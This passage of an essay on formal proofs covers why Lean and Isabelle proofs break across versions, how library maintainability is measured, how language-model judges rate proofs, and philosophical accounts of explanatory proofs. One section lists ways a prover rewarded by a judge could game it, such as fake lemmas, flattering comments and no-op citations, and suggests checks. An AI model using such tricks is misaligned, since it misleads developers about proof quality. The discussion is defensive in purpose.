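Elaboration can also slow down. Baanen and colleagues explain that as Mathlib adds more kinds of algebraic structure, typeclass inference has more possibilities to search. An unchanged proof can then exceed its heartbeat limit.

### A `simp` call in the middle of a proof

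The tactic `simp` is a common source of trouble because library authors keep adding lemmas to its database. Here is a small example:

```lean
def double (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

theorem double_add_zero (a b : ℕ) (h : double a = b) :
    double (a + 0) = b := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

`simp` removes the `+ 0`, which leaves the goal `double a = b`. `rw [h]` then replaces `double a` with `b`, and Lean closes the remaining goal, `b = b`, automatically. Now suppose that someone adds a true and useful lemma to the library and marks it for `simp`:

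```lean
@[simp] theorem double_eq (n : ℕ) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

With this rule, `simp` goes one step further and leaves `2 * a = b`. `rw [h]` then fails because it can't find `double a`. The error appears on the `rw` line, but the cause is a new lemma that may be in another file.

The usual remedy is to list the lemmas that `simp` may use. The variant `simp?` records which rules it applied and suggests a minimal list, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Invoking the Simplifier*. Here it would suggest `simp only [add_zero]`, which later additions to the database can't affect. The Lean Language Reference's *Terminal vs Non-Terminal Positions* advises against plain `simp` in mid-proof for this reason. The listed version can still break if `add_zero` is renamed, but that is usually a smaller risk than changes to the database.

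Another remedy is to replace both lines with `simpa using h`, which simplifies the goal and the hypothesis and checks that they match. Both become `double a = b` under the old rules and `2 * a = b` under the new ones, so the proof works either way. This version is also shorter, so a length penalty would favor it.

Mathlib automatically checks for the problem. It warns when a tactic that needs a goal of a particular form, such as `rw`, follows one with a less predictable result, such as `simp`. It exempts tactics like `ring`, whose output is more predictable.

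A call at the end of a proof is safer, but it can still break. Isabelle2021-1 added simplification rules for the larger of two numbers, and a proof that had ended with `auto` stopped working. The new rules led `auto` in the wrong direction, and its simplifier can't backtrack. Replacing `auto` with `blast` fixed the proof.

Automation can even break a proof by becoming stronger. If `simp` starts closing a goal it used to leave open, the next command has no goal to work on and produces an error. Luan and colleagues found 99 errors of this kind in Isabelle, 93 of them in proofs that list commands without stating the intermediate goals.

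### Which causes are most common

Luan and colleagues traced the causes of 890 sampled failures. The percentages here come from their counts:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Something has a new name or location | 38% |
| The same mathematics has a new form | 31% |
| Isabelle's internal programming code changed | 12% |
| Automation or its rules changed | 7% |
| Imports conflict or are missing | 6% |
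| The organization of modules changed | 3% |
| A definition changed its meaning | 3% |
| Unknown | 1% |

Half of the 12,079 failures were references to facts that Isabelle could no longer find. This supports the idea that a proof that names fewer lemmas has less that can break. Changes to automation accounted for 29% of the sampled failures in which Isabelle could read a command but the command no longer worked.

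These are shares of the failures. Luan and colleagues don't report how many lemma references or automation calls the proofs contained, so the shares don't show how likely a particular reference or call is to break.

### An archive that repairs its proofs

The proofs in this study came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of contributed Isabelle work. Eberl, one of its editors, gives its size as 929 articles and 5.3 million lines in the talk *The Archive of Formal Proofs*. Unlike an ordinary data repository, the archive guarantees that its entries will continue to work. Older versions of entries also remain available, according to its *About* page.

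The main rule in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is that anyone who breaks an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two. After every change to Isabelle or the archive, automatic tests check all but the slowest entries. Editors also ask authors to remove brittle steps before an entry is accepted.

According to Eberl, work outside the archive quickly stops running unless a company or a large research group maintains it. This happened to a formal proof of the prime number theorem. The archive's guarantee that its entries keep running may discourage improvements to Isabelle, though, because even a small change can break many entries.

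Archived proofs still break often. Luan and colleagues' counts give about one failure per 1,100 lines of the previous archive for Isabelle2021-1, and about one per 2,100 for Isabelle2023. The proofs survive because people repair them. Mathlib's contributors also repair proofs inside the library, but usually nobody maintains a prover's output in a saved dataset.

### Goedel-Prover-V2 under two versions

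Gu and colleagues noticed the effect of versions on the prover whose proofs they were shortening. (Each Mathlib release here has the number of the Lean version it works with.)

| | Mathlib 4.9 | Mathlib 4.19 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 64 attempts | 90% | 80% |
| PutnamBench, 184 attempts | 86 problems | 75 problems |

The drop on miniF2F is about 24 of the 244 test problems. Gu and colleagues don't state whether they rechecked the same proofs or sampled new ones. They probably rechecked the PutnamBench proofs, since Goedel-Prover-V2's developers supplied them, but they sampled the miniF2F proofs themselves.

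New samples would probably not change the interpretation much. A prover that never sees Lean's output writes the same kinds of proofs whichever version checks them, so resampling would add only random variation. However, a prover that revises its drafts using Lean's error messages could partly adapt to the new version.

These figures can understate how many individual proofs broke, because a problem drops out only when all of its valid proofs fail. If a problem has five valid proofs, each with an independent 50% chance of breaking, all five will break about 3% of the time.

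On the other hand, the older scores may be too high. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean 4.9.0 involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma. When `apply?` was combined with a certain kind of error, Lean silently dropped the theorem instead of sending it to the kernel. Some invalid PutnamBench proofs by another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, passed this way. It is unknown whether any of Goedel-Prover-V2's did.

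### Shortened proofs under later versions

Lu and colleagues tested directly whether shortening affects durability. They took three sets of proofs that passed in version 4.19: Goedel-Prover-V2's originals, ProofOptimizer's shortened versions, and versions rewritten by their own system, Lean Refactor. They then compiled all three, unchanged, under each release up to 4.29. (Their appendix calls the originals human-written, which is a mistake.) The table gives the number that still passed:

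| Version | miniF2F: original | miniF2F: ProofOptimizer | miniF2F: Lean Refactor | PutnamBench: original | PutnamBench: ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench: Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 194 | 194 | 194 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 4.22 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 4.23 | 151 | 170 | 175 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| 4.29 | 140 | 161 | 166 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

By version 4.29, 86% of Lean Refactor's miniF2F proofs still passed, compared with 72% of the originals. But on PutnamBench, only 57% of Lean Refactor's proofs still passed, compared with 69% of the originals. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect of shortening proofs depends on the problem set.

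Nearly all of the difference arose in the upgrade from version 4.22 to 4.23. Until then, the three sets were almost level on both benchmarks. On miniF2F, the originals lost 36 proofs in that upgrade and Lean Refactor's versions lost 14. On PutnamBench, the originals lost 3 and Lean Refactor's versions lost 13. After that, all three sets lost proofs at about the same rate.

Lu and colleagues don't identify what changed in 4.23. Proofs by one prover tend to share patterns, so a change to a single popular tactic could have caused many of the 36 failures. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the next upgrade will affect proofs, even though the differences in the table are large.

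The original proofs may also have been at a disadvantage. Goedel-Prover-V2 did better with the older Mathlib, so its proofs may contain names that still worked in 4.19 but were due for removal. A system rewriting those proofs in 4.19 could have removed the old names by chance. A fairer comparison would start from long proofs by a prover trained on 4.19.

Lean Refactor may also have had an advantage, because it used a collection of rewriting strategies built from proofs in Lean 4.24. ProofOptimizer did almost as well without one, which suggests that the collection was not the main reason for the miniF2F result.

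Using fewer library results doesn't seem to be enough to make proofs durable. In a separate experiment, Lean Refactor reduced the number of outside theorems and definitions in 51% of miniF2F proofs and 64% of PutnamBench proofs, and increased it in 6% and 15%, respectively. If fewer dependencies were the deciding factor, its PutnamBench proofs should have lasted longer than the originals.

### The chance of breaking and the cost of repair

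Automation can protect a proof from small library changes. In AlphaProof's olympiad proof, `hz.le.trans hyz` depends on the names `le` and `trans`, while `linarith` proves the same inequality without naming any lemma. But `simp` and `grind` depend on rules that don't appear in the proof's source, and a change to any of them can break a proof even if it names no lemmas.

Suppose each step in a 50-step proof has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking in an upgrade. The proof then has a 22% chance of breaking. A single automation call that could replace it and had a 10% chance of breaking would be less than half as likely to break.

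Repair time could reverse the short proof's advantage. If each broken step takes two minutes to fix, the long proof needs an average of half a minute of repair per upgrade. If a failed automation call requires a new proof that takes an hour to find, the short proof needs an average of six minutes.

If the final `nlinarith` in the shortened proof of abc = −56 stopped working, a person repairing it would know that a = −4 but would have to work out b and c again. The 214-token original states b = 2 and c = 7 as separate facts, so an error in one of them would be easier to find and fix.

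Luan and colleagues' data on repairs suggest that automation is less of a problem when it proves a small, stated claim. Of the fixes they examined, 36% were simple edits such as replacing names, and 22% changed only the command that finished a goal or the facts passed to it. Another 21% required new definitions or proofs. A line like `have hb : b = 2 := by linarith` names no library lemma, and if `linarith` fails, whoever repairs the proof has a specific claim to prove by another method. A length penalty discourages this style because stating the claim makes the proof longer.

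Automatic repair is also improving. Luan and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on the broken Isabelle proofs, and it fixed 5% of the proof errors from the first upgrade, 20% from the second and 54% from the third. They think the increase comes from both improvements in Sledgehammer and differences between the upgrades.

For Lean, Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive in which AI agents repair whole projects after each upgrade. (AI also wrote nearly all of the paper.) "rc" in the table stands for release candidate, a preliminary version:

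| Upgrade to | Projects tested | Projects that failed to compile | Lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 25,583 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 5,653 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 5,221 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 5,951 |

Between 2% and 75% of projects failed, depending on the upgrade. These projects average about 15,000 lines, and a single error makes a project fail. The number of edited lines is a poor measure of repair work because it includes cleanup in projects that still compiled. The upgrade with three failures involved almost as many edited lines as the one with 97.

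In the last upgrade, 95 of the 97 repair jobs finished successfully, although the archive needed further fixes before everything compiled together. If agents can repair nearly all broken proofs, the difference in the resources needed to repair long and short proofs may matter less. But Ilin has no records of the resources the work used and doesn't compare proof styles. A useful test would give the same agent broken long and short proofs of the same theorems and record the computation each repair needed.

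A successful repair can also change what a project proves. Some repairs in the last upgrade strengthened the assumptions of supporting results, so those results now apply to fewer cases. Ilin notes that a successful build does not establish that every statement is equivalent to its old version.

An update can also change a definition that a theorem uses, so that the proof still passes but the theorem means something else. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) argues that maintainers therefore have to review such changes and explain their consequences to users. A project can avoid repairs by staying on an old version, but then it misses any later corrections to the definitions it uses.

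## Measuring whether a proof can be read and maintained

When Mathlib's maintainers accept a proof, they become responsible for repairing it indefinitely, as the Lean community explains in *Mathlib's values*, so they ask contributors to write code that is unlikely to need repairs. They call a proof with no gaps "a starting point, not an end point". A length penalty covers only a small part of what they want from a proof besides having no gaps.

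### What maintainers look for

The Lean Community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists questions for reviewers of proposed additions to Mathlib (pull requests), covering style, documentation, location, possible improvements and fit with the rest of the library. New reviewers can start with formatting and names, but judging whether a result fits the library usually takes several months of experience.

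A length penalty doesn't reward a prover for getting most of these things right. For example, Mathlib has strict naming conventions, under which `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1` should be `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. Gu and colleagues' token count wouldn't favor the conventional name, and it doesn't reward the sketch that the review guide calls for in the comments of any complicated proof.

Maintainers also care about how general a statement is. If a theorem is true without assuming that a set is compact, they want the version without that assumption, because otherwise everyone who uses the theorem has to prove compactness first. A prover usually can't change the theorem it is given, but it writes the statements of its intermediate lemmas.

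Mathlib's review standards favor short proofs in some ways. Reviewers check whether the library already has a result, and citing an existing theorem is usually shorter than proving it again. They also treat a long proof as a hint that it could be split into lemmas or simplified. Contributors may "golf" a proof (make its code as short as possible) if it stays readable. Golfing is generally fine for trivial results.

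Mathlib accepts AI-written code under conditions set out in the Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. Contributors must name the tools they used and explain how they used them. They must also understand all the code and be able to vouch for it. Rothgang, who reviews contributions, had argued on the community's forum in September 2025 for disclosure because people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes. The policy adds that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that reviewing it can take maintainers more effort than the contribution is worth.

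Models have improved a lot since March, but the concern remains. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI, but warns that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), a review of that essay, reports that Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues would rather discard poor AI-generated code and redo it with AI's help than clean it up.

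### Counting features across whole libraries

Asher and Pellegrino looked for measurable differences between code that people review and code that they don't. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI helped to draft some of it. They call it AI-generated if AI systems write it with little or no line-by-line review. Mathlib, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics) are in the first group:

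| Library | Written by | Declarations | Theorems with an inline claim | Text used once | Instances | Private | Theorems with 3+ explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 254,173 | 10% | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | People | 4,776 | 15% | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | People | 13,915 | 21% | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 38,365 | 25% | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
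| Tau Ceti | AI | 366,101 | 30% | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 109,786 | 37% | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas | AI | 84,645 | 49% | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |

The columns measure how easily other code can build on a library:

- An inline claim is a fact that a proof states and proves for its own use, with `have` or `suffices`. No other proof can cite it.
- "Text used once" is the share of the library's text in declarations that exactly one other declaration uses.
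- An instance supplies a fact to typeclass inference, so that general theorems apply to a new structure automatically.
- Other files can't use a private declaration.
- An explicit argument is something that a user has to write out when citing the theorem.

The AI-generated libraries also have longer proofs, with a median of 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. At this scale, short proofs go with careful review. But Mathlib's proofs are short largely because they can cite many small lemmas, so their brevity is not evidence that packing more work into each tactic improves a proof.

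The purpose of the proofs could explain much of the difference in their structure, since 31% of theorems in Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs have an inline claim, about the same as in Tau Ceti. On the other measures the archive is similar to Mathlib, with 6.4% instances, 3.3% private declarations and 19% of theorems with three or more explicit arguments. Authors decide these things when they state a definition or theorem, so a penalty on proof length would hardly affect these choices.

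CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap between their median proof lengths of 12 and 34 tokens. But the two libraries still differ in size and aim, and Mathlib has had many years of cleanup that the other libraries haven't. Text used once is a less reliable sign than the other measures, since FormalFrontier does better on it than PhysLib.

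Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether their measures improve when someone improves the code. Someone could check this by taking lemmas from a well-organized part of Mathlib, pasting their proofs back into the theorems that cite them, and seeing whether the measures get worse. Until then, the counts show how the libraries differ, but not whether a reviewer would prefer one proof to another.

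### Language models as reviewers

Such counts apply to a whole library. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored individual proofs using a language model with a written rubric. The paper tested a system that reorganizes finished proofs. The system picks out fragments of a proof, designs more general lemmas from them, proves the lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. The baseline was a coding agent that used a refactoring command to do the whole job in one session.

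Both systems reorganized 96 AI-written proofs of PutnamBench problems, with a median of about 160 lines, and 12 proofs of problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The judge gave each result a score from 1 to 5 in five areas:

| | Putnam 2025: baseline | Putnam 2025: Proof-Refactor | PutnamBench: baseline | PutnamBench: Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.01 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
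| Lemma statements | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactics | 4.04 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Reuse | 4.00 | 4.29 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Readability | 3.99 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Average | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Words removed from the file | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

Both systems shortened the files slightly on average, although neither tried to minimize length. The system that removed less text scored higher on the 2025 problems, while the system that removed more scored higher on PutnamBench. Ranking the systems by the number of words removed would therefore have put the wrong one first on one of the two problem sets.

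The scores should be read with some caution. Human reviewers preferred the same version as the judge on 75% of the 28 problems they reviewed, but with so few problems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 87%. The judge also wasn't blind, because the rubric's labels for the two versions reveal which system produced each.

In a follow-up test on the 2025 problems and 48 of the PutnamBench ones, Proof-Refactor's average score was 0.31 higher, but it lost 52.2% of its comparisons and won only 39.1%. Fu and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the original proofs, but five of its figures match the gains over the baseline in the main experiment, so it is unclear which proofs Proof-Refactor lost to. Either way, the positive average must come from large gains on a minority of problems.

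Proof-Refactor also consulted a second language model when choosing fragments and designing lemmas. Without that model, the average change fell from +0.31 to −0.55, so dividing the work into stages was evidently not enough by itself.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested judges against decisions that Mathlib's reviewers had already made. The test used 218 pairs from past pull requests, each made up of the version a contributor first submitted and the version Mathlib accepted after revision. A judge scored each version without knowing that the other existed, and was counted as right if it scored the accepted version higher.

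The scores covered use of the library, choice of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. The judge could make up to 20 tool calls to search Mathlib as it stood when the contributor made the change. In one pull request, the first version reconstructed a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version cited it in one line. The judge found the existing theorem and lowered the first version's score.

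Caldwell ran six models as judges, three times each:

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.03 |

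All six models scored above the 50% that guessing would give, so their verdicts reflect something that reviewers care about. But rerunning the same judge reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. One comparison between two versions of a judge showed a clear difference in one run (p = 0.006) and no clear difference in another (p = 0.34).

The best score may be somewhat inflated. Claude Sonnet 5 also selected the pairs, by deciding which pull requests had changed significantly during review, so the test may favor differences that this model detects. The judges may also have seen the accepted versions in training, since these are part of a public library. There is no figure for how often two human reviewers would agree. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), on informal proofs, notes that mathematicians may disagree about which proof is more elegant, so even a perfect judge might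 not reach 100%.

Caldwell doesn't report how often the accepted version was the shorter one, but the pairs are public, so anyone could check. If it was shorter in 75% of pairs, a token count would do as well as most of these judges with almost no compute. If the figure was closer to 50%, length would be nearly useless for predicting what reviewers accept.

### Two edits that change length in opposite directions

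Individual edits show why length is an unreliable guide. The review guide has an example in which golfing makes a proof clearer. The fragment proves that e^(x log b) approaches 0 as x grows, for a number b between −1 and 0. (Lean defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value.) With the hypotheses renamed, the original version is:

```lean
have hlog : log b = log (-(-b)) := by simp
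rw [hlog, log_neg_eq_log]
have hpos : 0 < -b := by linarith
have hneg : log (-b) < 0 := by
  rw [log_neg_iff hpos]; linarith
refine tendsto_exp_atBot.comp ?_
rw [tendsto_const_mul_atBot_of_neg hneg]
show atTop ≤ atTop
rfl
```

The reviewer's version has three outermost tactics instead of eight. It begins with the main argument, a single `refine` that combines two library theorems. The first (`tendsto_exp_atBot`) is that eʸ approaches 0 as y goes to minus infinity. The second (`tendsto_const_mul_atBot_of_neg`) implies that a negative number times x goes to minus infinity as x grows. A `rw` and a `linarith` then prove that log b is negative. The original obscures this argument with a double negation and a final step that proves only the trivial fact `atTop ≤ atTop`.

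Even here, the reader loses something, because the original states that `log (-b) < 0` and the new version leaves that fact as an unnamed goal. A Mathlib reviewer who recognizes the theorem names will hardly need it stated, but a newcomer might.

Fu and colleagues give an example of the opposite. Problem A2 from the 1971 Putnam competition asks for every polynomial P with P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1. The solution uses the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, …, in which each term is 1 more than the square of the previous term. P maps every term to itself, so P(x) − x has infinitely many roots, and P(x) must be x.

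The baseline's version proves inside the main theorem that these particular numbers are roots of this particular polynomial. Proof-Refactor's version states a separate lemma, shown here without the declarations of its variables:

```lean
lemma image_val_subset_roots (hp : p ≠ 0)
    (h : ∀ i ∈ s, p.eval (f i) = 0) :
    (s.image f).val ⊆ p.roots
```

The lemma applies to any nonzero polynomial p and any finite collection of values f(i) at which p is zero. Not counting comments, about 10 lines in the baseline's proof become about 12 in the new one. The change is an improvement by Mathlib's criteria because other proofs can use the lemma and the main theorem's proof no longer depends on how Lean stores a list of roots.

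Other lemmas in the same file are harder to justify. Two of them prove that the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, … is never negative and always increases, and each is used only to prove this theorem. They make the main proof easier to scan, but probably nobody else will cite them.

Good lemmas can also shorten a proof. The original proof of problem B6 from 1968, about compact sets of rational numbers, has 86 lines. The baseline moved a long argument into a lemma that applies only to the rationals, the point 0 and one rate of convergence, which left 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead proved a lemma about convergence to any point in a very general kind of space. The main proof could then cite a Mathlib theorem in place of the long argument, and the result has 52 lines.

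### When a lemma pays for itself

Whether a length penalty discourages a lemma depends on how often the same piece of text uses it. Let the lemma's statement take s tokens, its proof b tokens and each citation u tokens. A prover that needs the fact k times can repeat the proof every time, for kb tokens, or state the lemma once and cite it, for s + b + ku tokens. The lemma makes the text shorter only if

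(k − 1)b > s + ku.

A lemma used only once never shortens the text, because its proof would not have been repeated anyway. In human-written libraries, a typical statement has about 35 tokens and a typical proof about 15. If each citation takes 5 tokens, a lemma of this size breaks even at five uses and saves text from the sixth. If its proof had 60 tokens instead, it would save text from the second use.

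Developers usually reward a prover for one theorem at a time. If a lemma in one proof also shortens the proofs of five later theorems, the prover gets no credit for that when it writes the first proof, so a length penalty discourages reusable lemmas. A developer could reduce this bias by having the prover work on a group of related theorems and penalizing the total length of their proofs, with each shared lemma counted once. Leaving the statements of new lemmas out of the count would be simpler, but a prover could then state dozens of useless lemmas without penalty.

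The calculation also explains why a length penalty favors citing Mathlib. The penalty counts only the citation, because somebody else has already written the cited statement and its proof.

### If the judge's score became a reward

Caldwell suggests training models with ProofJudge's scores as a reward, so that they write better proofs before anyone reviews them. A gated reward of this kind could encourage qualities that a length penalty does not measure, but it would also encourage anything else that raises the score.

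Fu and colleagues' rubric addresses some of the likely tricks. It gives no credit for the number of lemmas or for a shorter proof. The judge must penalize "fake modularity", such as lemmas that merely restate another lemma, unused lemmas, and one enormous lemma containing the entire original proof. The judge must also penalize broad tactics such as `simp_all` and `grind` when they hide the main idea, but not when they close a routine goal.

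Software can detect the crudest of these tricks without a judge. If a theorem's proof term doesn't refer to a lemma, directly or through other lemmas, the proof doesn't need that lemma. A prover could evade this test by citing the lemma in a step that does nothing, so the training system would first have to remove unnecessary steps, as Gu and colleagues did before shortening proofs.

A reward based on library statistics would be easier to exploit. A prover penalized for inline claims could turn every `have` into a private lemma and cite it once. The count of inline claims would fall to zero, but the reader would have to follow the same argument across many declarations. A developer who also tracked the shares of private declarations and of text used once would notice, because both would rise. The prover could then lower the share of private declarations by deleting the word `private`.

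Comments are another weak point, because a language model judging the proof reads them but the kernel ignores them. A prover might learn to describe a narrow lemma as a general one, or add remarks that make an ordinary proof sound well designed. Removing comments before judging would prevent this, but would also remove the documentation that reviewers want. A developer could score each proof with and without its comments and examine those whose scores differ greatly.

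Noise in the judge's scores would be a problem even if the prover never exploited the judge. When every proof in a group is valid, GRPO would magnify small differences in score, many of them random, just as it magnifies small differences in length. If a judge prefers the better of two proofs 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. Running the judge repeatedly doesn't help with errors it makes every time, which are the ones a prover can learn to exploit.

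Judging proofs with a language model during training would also be expensive. At Caldwell's prices, judging all 1,024 proofs from one of Milikic and colleagues' training steps would cost about $710 with Claude Sonnet 5 and about $15 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the least reliable of the six models. Judging only the proofs that Lean accepts would cost less.

Developers can test a judge before they train with it. *CertJudge* (2026) describes a way to do this by making controlled changes to Lean theorems and specifications and checking whether the judge's scores respond as they should. The tests include adding bugs and checking that scores are stable. Judges that did well on these tests also tended to agree with people, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.91 on human-labeled examples, though this doesn't establish that the judges would stay reliable in use.

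The same approach could test whether a judge can be gamed. Adding an unused lemma, restating a Mathlib theorem under a new name or inserting a flattering comment should never raise a proof's score. Even a judge that passes can have weaknesses that nobody thought to test. The developer should therefore also score samples throughout training with a second judge that isn't used in the reward, and have people review some of them. If the training score keeps rising but the second judge's scores don't and the reviewers see no improvement, the prover is probably exploiting the first judge.

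## Is a shorter proof a better explanation?

Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because some proofs show why a theorem holds and others only establish that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces this distinction back to Aristotle. Explanation is separate from readability, since even a well-organized Lean proof can give no idea why its theorem is true. A preference for short proofs would favor explanatory ones only if short proofs usually explained more than long ones.

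### Hilbert's simplest proof

When the mathematician David Hilbert published his list of 23 unsolved problems in 1900, he left out a 24th he had considered, about the simplest proof of a theorem. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks and included a translation in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003). Hilbert wanted criteria for simplicity and believed that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof". For theorems of elementary geometry, such as Pythagoras's, he suggested counting the steps.

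The French mathematician Émile Lemoine had already done something similar for ruler-and-compass drawings. In 1888 he reduced them all to five kinds of basic operation, such as placing one end of the compass on a given point, and scored each drawing by the number of operations it took.

Hilbert's phrase "under a given set of conditions" matters because a proof's length depends on what the writer may use without proof. AlphaProof's olympiad proof needs only two tactics partly because Mathlib supplies the weighted AM-GM inequality. If a library already contains the theorem itself, the shortest proof just cites it, which doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

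A proof's length also depends on what one counts. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) notes that researchers usually count inference steps but could also consider the size of the statements in each step. If a proof has fewer steps, those steps may be more complicated.

The choice of axioms can make an even greater difference, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1936. One example is a sentence about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols." (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If such a proof existed, the sentence would be false, and one could prove this in Peano arithmetic by checking that proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true.

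That argument takes a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. A stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent has a short proof of the sentence. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence only by something like ruling out every shorter string of symbols, which takes at least a googolplex symbols. The short proof also explains more, since it gives a reason why Peano arithmetic has no shorter proof, but it is short because it starts from a stronger assumption.

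Hilbert also wanted mathematicians to compare two proofs of a theorem until they could derive each from the other, or see exactly which assumptions differed. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) says that many writers overlook this part of the problem. Proofs that look very different can share an idea. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) gives the example of Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses the language of topology but has the same computational content as Euclid's.

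### What makes a proof explanatory

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes an object in the theorem from others of its kind. If we change the object, we should be able to see how the theorem changes.

One of Steiner's examples is a proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the factorization of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b², and the two can't be equal. The same argument works for √3 by counting 3s. It fails for √4, as it should, because √4 is 2.

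Steiner doesn't count shortness as part of what makes a proof explanatory. The classic proof that √2 is irrational, which shows that a/b can't be in lowest terms, needs only simple facts about even and odd numbers. The proof he prefers relies on the theorem that every number has a unique prime factorization, so it is longer if one has to prove everything from scratch. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reports that Steiner's theory is no longer popular, and critics have found proofs that mathematicians consider explanatory but that don't fit the theory.

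Philip Kitcher argues that explanation comes from unification, which means deriving as many results as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to n by writing the sum forward and then backward underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). The same pattern works for any evenly spaced numbers.

For Kitcher, economy means using few argument patterns across a whole body of mathematics, so a long proof that uses a familiar pattern can be a better explanation than a short one that needs a special trick. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they restrict the form of the argument. This would presumably rule out "call `grind`" as a unifying pattern, even though it proves many theorems.

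A difficulty for Kitcher's theory comes from real closed fields, number systems with the same basic algebra as the real numbers. A general theorem lets one transfer a result proved for the real numbers to every other real closed field. The mathematician Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this method because it establishes the result for the other fields without explaining it. The philosophers Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu applied Kitcher's theory to methods in this area and found that it conflicted with mathematicians' judgments.

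Marc Lange thinks that what explains a theorem depends on what is striking about it. For example, if a polynomial with real coefficients has the root a + bi, then a − bi is also a root. A proof by calculation makes this symmetry look like a coincidence. Lange explains it by the fact that the laws of complex arithmetic remain true if we replace i with −i everywhere. Real coefficients stay the same, so the replacement turns the root a + bi into the root a − bi.

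Lange sees nothing to explain in a theorem that has no striking feature. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4. When a result is strikingly simple, Lange thinks the explanation should come from a similarly simple feature of the problem, which doesn't require the proof to be short.

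In *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, Wilhelm proposes that the more explanatory of two proofs is the one that better balances simplicity and depth. Length matters directly because simplicity depends on the number of lines, their length and the number of nonlogical symbols. Depth is how much the proof reveals about the structures involved, which Wilhelm illustrates with examples but doesn't define.

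One of these examples, from Lange, uses a calculator keypad. Typing the three digits of a row, column or main diagonal, then the same digits in reverse order, gives a six-digit number such as 123321 or 852258. All 16 such numbers are divisible by 37. One proof consists of 16 divisions. A better one uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is then 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37.

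When written on paper, the better proof is also shorter. But in Lean, a single `decide` could check all 16 cases, so the brute-force proof would have the shorter source text. Wilhelm avoids this problem by measuring formal proofs in which every step is explicit, so the divisions that `decide` hides would still count toward the length.

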